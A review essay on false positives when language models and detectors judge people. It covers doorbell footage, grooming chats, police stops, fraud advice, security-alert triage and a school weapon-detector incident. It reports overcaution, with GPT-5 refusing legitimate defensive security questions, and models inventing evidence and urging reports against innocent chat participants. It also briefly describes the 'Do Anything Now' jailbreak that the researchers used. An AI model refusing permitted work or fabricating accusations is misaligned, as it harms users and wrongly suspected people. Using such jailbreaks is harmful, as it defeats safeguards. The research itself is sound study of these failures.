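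These false positive rates may overstate the rates for ordinary visitors. People tend to post footage that worried them, so the harmless videos on Neighbors probably look more suspicious than a typical delivery. The low values of d' are harder to attribute to the choice of videos, although thieves in posted videos may also be unusually hard to recognise from ten frames.

### Seeing no crime and still calling the police

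A model can report no crime and still recommend calling the police without contradicting itself, although Jain and colleagues call this combination "norm inconsistency". A model that puts the chance of a burglary at 10% should answer "no" when asked whether a crime is happening, but it may still be right to recommend calling the police if it treats a missed burglary as much worse than a needless call.

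The crime question is also narrower because it covers only what is happening now, while a resident might reasonably call the police about a theft that has just ended or a person who seems to be preparing one. Somebody who is lost or hurt may need the police without having done anything wrong.

The experiment therefore can't show that every "yes" to the police question was a mistake, but it does show that an operator can get hundreds of extra alarms from the same footage by asking what to do instead of what is happening. An assigned role didn't cause the increase, since neither prompt gave the model an identity and the two differed only in the final question.

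The question may also have changed what the models reported seeing. In one published example, GPT-4 answered the crime question by describing a person near a door "checking or reading some papers". When answering the police question, it described the same person as going through "what looks like someone else's mail" and "suspiciously lingering". The annotators had recorded a visitor waiting for a resident. This is a single example chosen by the researchers as an illustration, but it resembles Zhou's experiment on earthquake damage, where adding fear changed a model's verdicts mostly by changing its descriptions.

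### Neighbourhoods

The models received no addresses, but Jain and colleagues knew roughly where each camera was and matched the locations with census data. With activity, time of day and other factors held equal, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in neighbourhoods with more white residents. When the white share of a neighbourhood was ten percentage points higher, GPT-4 recommended calling the police about 3 percentage points less often, and Gemini 1.6 points less often. Claude's estimate was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

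This result depends on the statistical controls. Without them, no model's false positive rate differed significantly between majority-white neighbourhoods and others. When a crime did occur, Gemini showed the opposite pattern, recommending calling the police more often in majority-white areas (65% against 52%). GPT-4's estimate uses only the 257 videos for which it gave an answer, and it refused more often in areas with fewer white residents.

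Jain and colleagues did not find that darker skin made any model more likely to recommend calling the police. Gemini was slightly less likely to recommend it for people with darker skin, partly because it gave more ambiguous answers about them. The researchers suspect that developers had worked hard on skin-tone bias in particular. If so, a model could pass a test that varies only the person's appearance and still react to the houses and streets behind them. The study can't identify which details of those surroundings affected the models.

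In the models' explanations, "casing the property" was one of the phrases most typical of Gemini's answers about areas without a white majority, while GPT-4 mentioned delivery workers more often for majority-white areas. But Gemini's typical phrases for majority-white areas included "house for burglary", so the wording alone is weak evidence of bias.

### Naming the danger

Naming a particular crime in a question can also raise suspicion. Prosser and Edwards (2024), in *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, tested this with online grooming, in which someone builds trust with a person, usually a child, to abuse them sexually. They gave six models eight real chat conversations, none of which involved grooming. Four were between adults and four were between people under 18. Half of the eight contained explicit sexual content, so a general safety warning could be reasonable for those.

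Prosser and Edwards collected 3,840 answers. Half gave advice to the participants, and half assessed whether one of them was "at risk" or, in a second version of the question, "at risk of online grooming". The researchers scored each assessment from 2, for a well-argued finding of no grooming, to −2, for a definite and harmful accusation, with 0 for an inconclusive answer. The table shows their published scores averaged over the six conversations that no model refused to assess.

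| Model | "At risk?" | "At risk of online grooming?" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4 | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 1.82 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA 2 | 1.59 | 0.67 |
| Gemini | 1.15 | 0.25 |
| Mistral | 1.15 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.02 | 0.03 |

All six models did worse when asked about grooming than when asked about risk in general. Grooming should be harder to identify, because it is only one of the dangers a person might face. But part of the drop may come from the scoring. A model lost little or nothing if it answered the general question with a warning about strangers, but it had to take a position on grooming when asked the specific question.

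The models' reasons suggest that scoring isn't the whole explanation. According to Prosser and Edwards, naming grooming led models to invent facts and offer unconvincing evidence more often. Claude sometimes named different participants as the offender when it assessed the same conversation again. It also sometimes found that an adult was abusing a minor when the prompt specified two adults. These mistakes involve misreading or inventing evidence, not just applying a lower threshold.

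The general question also produced strained reasoning. LLaMA 2 and Mistral interpreted a boy's interest in "stuff" as a reference to drugs. Claude treated a girl's liking for Justin Bieber's music as a sign that she wanted male approval.

The advice could do more harm to the people involved than the assessment. Claude told some participants in harmless conversations to end them, and sometimes to report the other person to the authorities. Naming grooming had a less clear effect on the scores here, because a model could ignore the conversation and still give sound general safety advice.

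The experiment included no real grooming, so it can't show whether the specific question would have helped the models detect more of it. Like the doorbell study, it also assigned the models no role. But a role such as "child-protection investigator" names a danger too, and that alone might have a similar effect.

### Synthetic police officers

In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave models police roles far more detailed than "You are a police officer". They began each persona with a name, age, sex, ethnicity, education and other facts from a statistical model of officers. They then assigned it one of eight types, such as Enforcer, Tough Cop or Problem Solver. Finally, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene from the officer's life in the setting of a real police memoir, and added details of appearance, speech and mood.

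The personas took situational judgment tests, which describe a realistic problem at work and offer several ways to respond. Psychologists wrote 20 police scenarios, and a language model produced many variations of them. Every scenario had six reasonable responses, each matched to a personality trait: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness or openness. The main results come from Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model.

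Some types behaved much as their descriptions suggest. Avoiders, who shirk work or lack confidence, seldom chose responses that showed honesty-humility or extraversion (z-scores of −5.4 and −4.2, measured in standard deviations). Reciprocators, who are cooperative, chose agreeable and open responses more often (z-scores of about 2). All eight types did worse than the model without a persona on a test of emotional understanding, but better on a test of resisting common falsehoods.

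These results don't measure how threatening the personas found anyone. The researchers built different levels of threat, urgency and ambiguity into the scenarios for variety, but the model never rated the danger a person posed. All six responses were reasonable, so choosing one of them wasn't a false accusation. A Tough Cop may well see more threats than a Problem Solver, but testing this would require showing both the same ambiguous person and asking how likely that person is to be dangerous.

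The scenario explained 38.9% of the variation in responses and the persona only 3.8%. Every persona in that comparison was a police officer, so the 3.8% reflects differences between kinds of officers. The effect of being an officer at all could be larger or smaller. The drop in emotional understanding may be more relevant, because an officer persona that reads emotions poorly could mistake a frightened or numb person for a guilty one, as some listeners in Bean and colleagues' study of emergency calls seem to have done. Yost and colleagues didn't test for this mistake.

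### Hostile intent in a military setting

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, came closer to measuring suspicion. They repeated foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o in place of people, giving it personas built from the original participants' survey answers. In one task, participants read about a damaging military incident, with a number of deaths that varied between versions, and judged whether another country had caused it deliberately.

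The human participants and GPT-4o were more inclined to see hostility when more people had died, although a death toll is poor evidence of intent because an accident can kill many people. GPT-4o did this with and without a persona, so the personas didn't cause it.

The effect also appeared when a simulated leader decided after hearing from advisers. It was not statistically detectable when simulated equals discussed the incident and decided as a group, although human groups of equals showed it. In the transcripts, the simulated members seem to have settled on the phrase "without further information" and become cautious about judging intent. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the difference between the two kinds of group could be due to chance.

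Their simulated advisers judged a foreign state. None of these studies gives a model a military or intelligence role and measures how often it mistakes civilians for threats. The doorbell results would be a poor substitute for such a test, because a model responding as if it were in a war zone might treat threats as far more common and missing one as far more harmful.

### A model that checks the police

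Models can also protect people from unjustified suspicion. In the United States, police may stop a pedestrian only with reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest the person is involved in a crime. Abrams and Choi, in *Prose and Cons*, studied 41,332 stops in a large American city between 2014 and 2024. Lawyers who had sued over the city's stops judged each one by the officer's written reasons and considered 80.3% of them lawful.

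Abrams and Choi fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on some of these accounts and the lawyers' verdicts, then tested it on accounts it had not seen. The last column of the table gives the chance that each judge would rank a randomly chosen lawful stop above a randomly chosen unlawful one.

| Judge | Accuracy | Lawful stop ranked above unlawful one |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "lawful" | about 80% | 50% |
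| Law student | 77.0% | 76% |
| OpenAI's o3, with detailed instructions | 81.5% | 78% |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 83.4% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | 87.9% | 90% |

Abrams and Choi write that the model identifies illegal stops with 88% accuracy, but this figure is its accuracy on lawful and unlawful stops together, not the share of unlawful stops it caught. Approving every stop would score only about 8 points lower. The ranking column gives a better idea of the improvement, as it corresponds to a d' of about 1.8 for the fine-tuned model and 1.1 for o3.

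Fine-tuning therefore gave much better discriminability than detailed instructions did, although Llama 3 and o3 differ in other ways too. Even logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method based here only on which words appear, did better than o3 after training on the lawyers' verdicts. Examples of correct judgments seem to have helped more here than general ability. But only an organisation with thousands of expert verdicts can copy this approach.

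The published results also allow a choice of threshold. At one setting, the fine-tuned model flags 95% of unlawful stops and 40% of lawful ones. Out of 1,000 stops, 197 of them unlawful, it would flag about 187 unlawful and 321 lawful stops. At a more lenient setting, it would flag about 177 unlawful and 222 lawful stops, which means 99 fewer lawful stops to review but ten more unlawful ones missed. The model distinguishes unlawful from lawful stops about equally well at both settings (d' is about 1.9), so only the threshold differs.

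Errors here affect different people than in the doorbell study. A false alarm leads to a review of an officer who acted lawfully, while a miss leaves a pedestrian's unjustified stop unflagged. A cautious setting therefore protects people the police suspected, but it also leads to more reviews.

The model judges the officer's written account, which may leave out facts or make a weak reason sound strong. The judgments treated as correct are also the opinions of lawyers for one side. When the city's attorney judged 1,311 of the same stops, the two sides agreed on 87.0% of them, so it may be hard for any model to do much better than 88%.

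A lawful stop doesn't mean that the person is guilty. Officers found drugs, weapons or stolen property in 7.7% of all stops, although they frisked only about a fifth of the people they stopped. The fine-tuned model was weaker on frisks, which require reason to think that a person is armed and dangerous. Judging frisks is closer to threat attribution than judging stops is. Approving every frisk would have been right 73.6% of the time, while the fine-tuned model was right 76.9% of the time and o3 only 64.1%.

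### Investment scams

Fraud detection can mean judging whether a customer is a criminal, as a bank's model might, or whether someone else is trying to cheat the customer, as an adviser's model does. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, tested the second task in April 2026 by asking seven models and 1,201 people for advice on 12 investments. Six were frauds or strongly resembled known frauds, three were risky but legitimate, and three were ordinary funds. Half of the requests came from an investor who was already keen to buy.

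The models never recommended a fraudulent investment in their first reply, while people did so about 14% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models' warnings about these offers averaged 4.57 for a neutral investor and 4.64 for a keen one. However, the frauds were fairly easy to recognise. One promised returns of 40% a year with almost no fluctuation, and real swindlers are often more careful.

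There was little sign of false accusations, as the models gave almost no warnings about the three ordinary funds, which included an S&P 500 index fund and a government bond fund. But they recommended these funds only 44.1% of the time, while people recommended them 78.3% of the time. Declining to recommend a fund isn't the same as calling it a scam. The 44.1% is uncertain because GPT-4o decided which answers counted as recommendations. In a sample of 250 answers, Claude counted 20% as recommendations and GPT-4o counted 3.2%.

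Models differed more on the risky but legitimate investments, which warrant a warning about risk but not an accusation of fraud. With no role or other system prompt, Claude's warnings averaged 3.60 and Gemini's 1.93. Powdthavee considers Gemini's warnings too weak, but points out that investors who receive too many warnings may learn to ignore them.

In a follow-up, Powdthavee tested four of the models with three different system prompts and with no system prompt. The first described a supportive assistant who should "match the energy and enthusiasm" of users. The second described a professional adviser who gives balanced assessments. The third gave the adviser a "duty of care to protect clients from financial harm" and instructions to flag signs of fraud. The supportive prompt weakened warnings by 0.24 points for neutral investors and 0.44 for keen ones, while the duty-of-care prompt produced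 the strongest warnings.

This test used only the six fraudulent offers, and the models warned about every one under every prompt. A more suspicious prompt could therefore only make the warnings stronger or add false ones. The test couldn't measure false warnings because it included no legitimate investments. The protective prompt also combined a role with detailed instructions, so we can't tell whether the role caused the stronger warnings.

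### What fraud studies leave unmeasured

False accusations are a more direct concern when a model reviews bank customers, but little evidence has been published. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and systems for detecting or investigating fraud. Most reported how well a model did on stored data, but none reported how long each decision took, what it cost in dollars, or whether the model's probabilities were calibrated.

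A model is well calibrated if, among the customers to whom it gives an 80% chance of fraud, about 80% are committing fraud. Without knowing how well calibrated the model is, an operator who freezes accounts above 80% can't know how many innocent customers to expect among those frozen.

Gabani recommends that studies also specify which scores trigger an automatic action, which send the case to a person and which lead to nothing. The same false positive can mean a locked account at one bank and a two-minute check at another. Only 3 of the 18 sources included evidence about human reviewers or users, so it is mostly unknown whether reviewers catch a model's false accusations or accept them.

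One of the 18, a 2026 system by Ding and Zhou for detecting telephone fraud, prompts a model in several roles. Gabani doesn't report whether those roles changed how many innocent callers the system flagged. Powdthavee didn't test a fraud investigator role, so it remains unclear how that job title affects the treatment of honest customers.

Some of these gaps may be due to secrecy or the limits of the search. Banks have good reason not to publish details that criminals could use, and Gabani notes that the review contains little on traditional bank fraud, such as stolen card numbers. Gabani worked alone and stopped adding sources to the main count in May 2026. In a brief check in July, Gabani found newer papers on calibration and cost, though not all concerned fraud.

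Gabani also looked for studies of how appeals against a model's decisions work or turn out, and found none. For an honest customer with a frozen account, a quick and fair appeal could matter as much as a lower false positive rate. Successful appeals would also give the bank a record of its model's mistakes, which it could use to measure how often the model flags honest people.

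## Alert triage and weapon detection: evidence from working conditions

Banks publish little about how often their models wrongly flag honest customers, but computer-security teams have discussed false alarms openly for years. A security operations center (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its monitoring software raises an alert whenever activity matches a rule, such as one account logging in from two distant places within minutes. Junior analysts then triage each alert, either closing it as harmless or escalating it to more experienced colleagues. A closed alert may never be reviewed again. Escalating a harmless alert is a false positive, and closing an alert about a real attack is a miss.

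### Why most alerts are harmless

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centers and interviewed 21. The 99% figure is one lead analyst's estimate. Survey participants' estimates varied. One put real threats at 1 in every 100 alerts, and another at 50 in every 200.

Most of the harmless alerts were what one interviewee called "benign triggers", in which the rule works correctly but the activity is legitimate. One company sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off the alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, because real attackers use that command. Another team investigated a surge of strange network traffic before learning that colleagues sitting next to them had installed a new security tool. Clearing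 such alerts takes knowledge of the organisation, which a language model doesn't have if it sees only the alert.

Real attacks account for a tiny share of security alerts. Yang (2024) presented data from an American supercomputing center, including 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 and 227 reports of true attacks from two decades. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) report that measurements at one large site linked only about 0.01% of daily alerts to true attacks.

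Analysts also have reasons to over-report. Some of the analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed worked for firms that monitor other companies' networks, and they felt pressure to pass on anything suspicious in case they looked incompetent or their firm was fined. This fits the cost explanation, since a miss would hurt the analyst more than a false alarm. But frequent false alarms can also lead to misses. Before the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target, the company's software detected the intruders' malware, and a team in Bangalore escalated the alarm to a team in Minneapolis. The Minneapolis team took no action, possibly because it had learned to distrust such alarms.

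### What practitioners want from language models

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, August 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Most thought that models should lean toward false positives and leave the final check to people. Thurner and colleagues explained this preference by noting that an analyst can review and discard a false alarm, while a missed attack has far worse consequences.

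Besides giving opinions about how models should behave, some participants described false alarms they had seen. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anyone who doesn't know the schedule. Others had seen models flag emails as malicious because of broken English. That kind of error repeatedly affects people writing in a second language, but most participants showed little concern about bias.

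Leaning toward false positives is safe only if someone checks the model's output. The practitioners doubted that people always would, and rated over-reliance on the model as the most serious of the five risks they discussed. One manager expected reviewers to skip a check because the model had been right so far, and then to skip more. A few participants admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output. Checks can also be shallow. In a field study by Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), 12 SOC employees judged real alarms and made the right decision 83% of the time, but seldom gave the right justification.

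Participants also disagreed about what a model should do without asking anyone. One analyst wasn't worried about a model locking an employee's account by mistake, because an administrator could unlock it the next day. Another considered automatic actions too risky.

### Five designs that missed attacks

Practitioners' fear of missed attacks fits the results of a test called ALERT-BENCH. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) published it in October in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a network under attack and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. A model received one alert at a time, searched the records for related activity, and dismissed or escalated the alert.

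The researchers compared five common ways of organising a model's work, all using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. They then built their own system, AIDA. The counts below are taken or calculated from the published scores.

| Design | How it decides | Attacks escalated, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then answers | 134 | 1 |
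| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, each guided by earlier results | 109 | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Takes a majority vote of three ReAct investigations | 103 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its answer | 110 | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then asks and answers checking questions | 67 | 69 |
| AIDA | Uses separate agents to investigate, object and decide | 218 | 12 |

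The five common designs had false positive rates of 0.1% to 6.8%, but even the best of them missed 40.4% of the attacks.

Many of the misses followed an empty search. The models often treated an empty result, such as finding no other activity from the same address, as a sign that an alert was harmless, though it showed only that one search had found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For harmless alerts, finding records made a difference of at most 2.8 percentage points in any design. Still, only 211 of the five designs' 602 misses came after investigations that found no records at all, so empty searches can't explain most of them. Attacks that leave few records may also be harder to recognise for other reasons.

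Asking a model to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions on review, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. Its false positives rose from 8 to 65. In most of the changed cases the model had retrieved no new records, so it had become more suspicious by rereading the same evidence. Chain-of-Verification raised more false alarms and detected fewer attacks, and its d' (calculated from the published scores) fell from about 2.3 to 1.0.

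### AIDA

AIDA has four parts. The Strategist chooses the searches and proposes a verdict, and the Executor, an ordinary program, runs the searches. The Adversary then checks the proposal for faults using the evidence, but can't see the Strategist's private reasoning. The Judge makes the decision or asks for more investigation. Escalating an alert requires concrete evidence of malicious activity. Dismissing one requires either evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently thorough search, so an empty result alone isn't enough. On average, AIDA made 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

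AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks, or 3.1%. The paper doesn't state a false positive rate, but it follows from the recall of 0.969 and the F1 score of 0.958. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Rearranging this gives

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.958 × 0.969 / (1.938 − 0.958) ≈ 0.947

If the 218 detected attacks were 94.7% of all escalated alerts, AIDA escalated about 230 alerts, 12 of them harmless. That is 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, a false positive rate of about 1.2%. AIDA had a lower threshold for escalating than Direct-Prompt (a signal detection c of 0.2 against 1.4) and was apparently better at telling attacks from harmless alerts (a d' of 4.1 against 3.3), although Direct-Prompt's d' depends on a single false alarm.

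AIDA achieved this low rate with a security role. The Strategist's prompt describes it as an expert SOC analyst and states that a missed attack is substantially worse than a needless escalation. Models given the security-first email prompt, which also combined a security role with a push toward caution, blocked 57% of legitimate mail. AIDA's result shows that a security task, even with a security role and a warning about misses, does not always produce blanket suspicion.

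But Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA only as an analyst, never with a neutral identity, so the title might have raised its false positive rate slightly, lowered it or had no effect.

The study is more informative about how a second opinion affects suspicion. The Strategist alone would have escalated 43 harmless alerts, or 4.2%. The Judge overturned 31 of these proposed escalations and no correct ones. In one case, the user rebecca.blake logged in to her email seven times in three minutes, and the Strategist was 95% confident that this was an attack. The Adversary pointed out that no logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge closed the alert.

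In a smaller test with 54 attacks and 246 harmless alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 50 attacks and wrongly escalated 5 harmless alerts. This suggests that much of AIDA's advantage over the five common designs came from the Strategist's instructions, which include a warning that finding no related events doesn't make an alert benign. Wrong escalations rose to 9 when the Adversary had the final say and fell to 1 when the Judge did. An agent whose job is to find faults may be a poor final decision-maker, but these numbers are small, and the versions also differed in other ways.

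The researchers also gave AIDA's prompts to other models and ran the same 300 alerts.

| Model | Attacks escalated, of 54 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 246 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 50 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 30 |
| Gemma4 31B | 54 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 43 |

With identical roles and instructions, the false positive rate ranged from 0.4% to 17.5% across models. Qwen, one of the smallest models, matched GPT-4.1, so size doesn't explain the differences. Gemma caught every attack but escalated about one in eight harmless alerts. The smallest Llama did worse than chance, escalating a larger share of harmless alerts than of attacks.

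### How far the 1% figure reaches

The alerts in the main test were unusually easy to separate. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. An operator who knew this could have caught more attacks than AIDA, with no false positives, by escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest. On an ordinary network, the same errors often have innocent causes, because people mistype web addresses and follow dead links. The test material in the phishing experiment happened to favor the domain check in a similar way.

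AIDA's results on a second set of records, with more varied attacks, are somewhat reassuring. It caught 19 of 20 attacks and wrongly escalated 2 of 317 harmless alerts. However, both sets came from the same collection, and Tsegai and colleagues didn't test the system on alerts from a working SOC.

Attacks were also much more common in the tests than in practice. If 1 alert in 10,000 were an attack, as at the site that Ndichu and colleagues describe, AIDA, at the same rates, would escalate about 120 harmless alerts for every attack it caught. Analysts would still be spared nearly 99% of the alerts, but almost none of those they received would be attacks.

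### A comparison of models on the same task

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, March 2026) tested four models on 135 network alerts, 55 real and 80 harmless. The system prompt called each model "a highly skilled cybersecurity professional", and a neutral question asked whether the alert was a true or a false positive. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's results, with GPT-5's false alarms counted as half instead of zero to keep its d' finite.

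| Model | Real attacks recognised, of 55 | Harmless alerts called real, of 80 | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 0 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54 | 7 | 3.4 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 12 | 2.5 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 34 | 1.2 | −0.4 |

GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 43% of the harmless alerts as genuine, while Claude accepted 9%. Jajodia and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini is biased toward treating alerts as genuine. Its threshold for doing so was low, but Claude's was almost the same. The gap between the two models comes from how well each distinguishes genuine alerts from harmless ones (discriminability), which a higher threshold wouldn't improve.

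GPT-5's result isn't strictly comparable with the others. The model wrongly flagged the researchers' defensive questions as violations of its usage policy, so they used a jailbreak called "Do Anything Now", which typically asks a model to play an AI without restrictions. GPT-5 may therefore have had a second role that the other models lacked. As with AIDA, the test had no version without the security role.

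In a separate set of investigation tasks, the researchers reworded questions that presumed an attack to make them neutral. One original question asked which address was responsible for a port scan, in which an intruder probes a computer for ways in, and GPT-4o-mini wrongly named the computer being probed. When asked whether there was any evidence of a scan and, if so, who was responsible, the model examined the connections more closely and named the right address. Neutral wording didn't always help, though. In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a web address that the attacker had visited when the question presumed there was one, but missed it when the question left this open.

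### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

A false escalation in a SOC mostly wastes an analyst's time, but a false alarm from a school weapon detector can do much more harm to the person in the picture. These detectors recognise objects and have no role prompt, so their errors can't show whether roles cause suspicion. They do show what happens to people after a false alarm, and how institutions can pass an alarm on even after someone has recognised the mistake.

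Omnilert, an American security company, sells software that searches footage from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like guns. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that when a possible gun scores above a set threshold, the company's staff review the images before alerting the school. School officials then decide whether to involve the police. Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, connected the software to more than 7,000 cameras.

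On the evening of 20 October 2025, it raised an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline eight days later:

- At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert issued the alert.
- By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and canceled it.
- At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
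- At 7:23, the first officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

The software flagged an object as a possible gun. People decided within two minutes that it wasn't one, and the alert was canceled. But people changed the report as they relayed it, and by the time it reached the officers, it described a suspicious person who had a weapon.

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes what followed, based on the students' legal complaint. Four Black teenagers were waiting for a ride home after football practice when at least six police cars pulled up. Eight officers ran toward them, several with guns drawn. The officers made the boys kneel, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the boys for not running away, since "that would have been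 a real problem". On this account, the students' safety depended partly on reacting calmly to an accusation that made no sense to them.

According to Matthews, a separate investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the software had reacted to a combination of the student's hand movements, the object's position and the way it reflected light, not to the bag alone. The inspector general also found that users could miss a cancellation message if they enlarged the images or watched the video on a phone, and that weak school procedures allowed canceled alerts to reach the police as possible active threats. The report recommended changes to the notifications and more staff training. The school district said in a statement quoted by The Banner that the findings affirmed what it had already told the community.

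In November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers. Their claims include unreasonable searches, negligence and false imprisonment. The complaint alleges that the principal failed to acknowledge the cancellation and sent the school's police officer a screenshot from the original alert. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint's charge that officials "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols" against false alerts. The students want damages and a court order barring the schools and police from using Omnilert until they have adequate checks and training. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and passed it to people for review.

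The complaint cites the inspector general's investigation in alleging that more than 99% of the county's alerts were false positives, but the investigation's findings were narrower. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that then reached the schools required a call to the police. Fewer than 1 in 2,500 of the original detections therefore required one. Not all the others were mistakes, since some alerts involved replica guns or objects worth a closer look, much like the benign triggers in a SOC. The figures also don't give the detector's false positive rate, because they don't include the number of harmless scenes it ignored.

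Omnilert also faces a lawsuit for allegedly missing a gun. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville. A student injured in the attack sued in May 2026, alleging that the system was running but didn't identify the handgun before the shooting began. The student also alleges that Omnilert hadn't adequately disclosed how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and whether the weapon is visible. Raising the detector's threshold would prevent some false alarms but make a miss like this more likely. The police stop at Kenwood could have been avoided without changing the threshold, because the people responsible for checking the alert had already correctly judged it a false alarm.

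## Ways to calibrate suspicion

The best threshold for a weapon detector, or for a language model that judges people, depends on how common threats are, how much harm each kind of mistake does and how good the evidence is. Signal detection theory combines these into one rule.

### The best threshold

A likelihood ratio expresses how strong a piece of evidence is. It is the number of times more likely the evidence would be if the person were a threat than if he were harmless. In the doorbell example, a burglar was ten times as likely as a guest to behave like the man in the clip, so the ratio is 10. A judge who wants to keep the total harm low should flag someone only when

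likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (C(FA) / C(miss))

Here p is the base rate, and each cost is how much worse the mistake is than the right decision. This is another form of the earlier rule for the probability t. The evidence has to outweigh the odds that the person is harmless, but it can be weaker if a miss is worse than a false alarm.

If 1 visitor in 1,000 is hostile and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the model should flag a visitor only when the behavior it sees is more than about 20 times (999/50) as likely from a hostile visitor as from a harmless one. The behavior of the man in the clip falls short of that ratio, so the model should not flag him. If recent burglaries meant that 1 visitor in 400 was hostile, the required ratio would be about 8, and the same clip would justify a flag.

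For two bell curves of equal width, the best criterion, c, is the natural logarithm of the required ratio, divided by d'. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias* used this formula to calculate the best thresholds for monkeys in a perception experiment. With a required ratio of 20 and a d' of 1.5, c is 3.0/1.5 = 2.0. Then z(H) is 0.75 − 2.0 = −1.25 and z(FA) is −0.75 − 2.0 = −2.75, so the model should flag about 11% of hostile people and 0.3% of innocent ones.

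The table compares this threshold with the two prompts from the doorbell example, again for 100,000 visitors. Total harm counts each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 50.

| Judge | Hostile people flagged, of 100 | Innocent people flagged, of 99,900 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Best threshold (c = 2.0) | 11 | about 300 | about 4,800 |
| Assistant (c = 0.3) | 67 | about 14,700 | about 16,300 |
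| Guard (c = −0.5) | 89 | about 40,100 | about 40,600 |
| Best threshold with better evidence (d' = 3, c = 1.0) | 69 | about 620 | about 2,200 |

With misses and false alarms weighted this way, both prompts do more harm than a model that never flags anyone. Even the best threshold reduces the harm by only about 5%, because the evidence is weak and hostile people are rare. Doubling d' reduces the harm by more than half. The guard's threshold would be right only if a miss were about 2,100 times as bad as a false alarm.

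*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* describes a commuter who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive. If the sky looks much the same before wet days and dry ones, the commuter should mostly go by how often it rains. A model with weak evidence about a visitor should likewise go mostly by how rare burglars are, and so flag very few people.

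### Who decides the costs

The figure of 50 is a value judgment, so it can't be found by measuring the model. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) studied the same choice in medicine, where models decided whether patients needed emergency care. They argue that no single trade-off is right for everyone, since a crowded city hospital and an anxious parent may reasonably want different ones. When the prompt didn't mention how bad each kind of error was, the models still behaved as if they weighed the errors at some ratio, which varied between models and with how much reasoning a model did. So if an operator doesn't choose a ratio, the model will apply one that the operator doesn't know.

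In security work, misses usually hurt the operator while false alarms hurt innocent people, so an operator who sets the ratio alone may care too little about false alarms. Writing the ratio down at least gives the people affected, or a regulator, something specific to object to.

The right ratio also depends on what happens after a flag. If a guard only looks at the clip again, a miss may be 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and the lower threshold would be reasonable. If armed police arrive, as they did at Kenwood High School, a false alarm is much worse and the threshold should be much higher. One model may therefore need a different threshold for each action.

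### How models use a stated base rate

The simplest way to apply the rule would be to put the base rate in the prompt and let the model take it into account. In November 2026, Laubrock tested how well this works when models judge whether a text is AI-written. Laubrock told the models in one version of the prompt that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and in the other that 80% did. Laubrock made 72 comparisons between the two versions, using six families of small open models at different stages of training, three kinds of text and both orders of the answer options.

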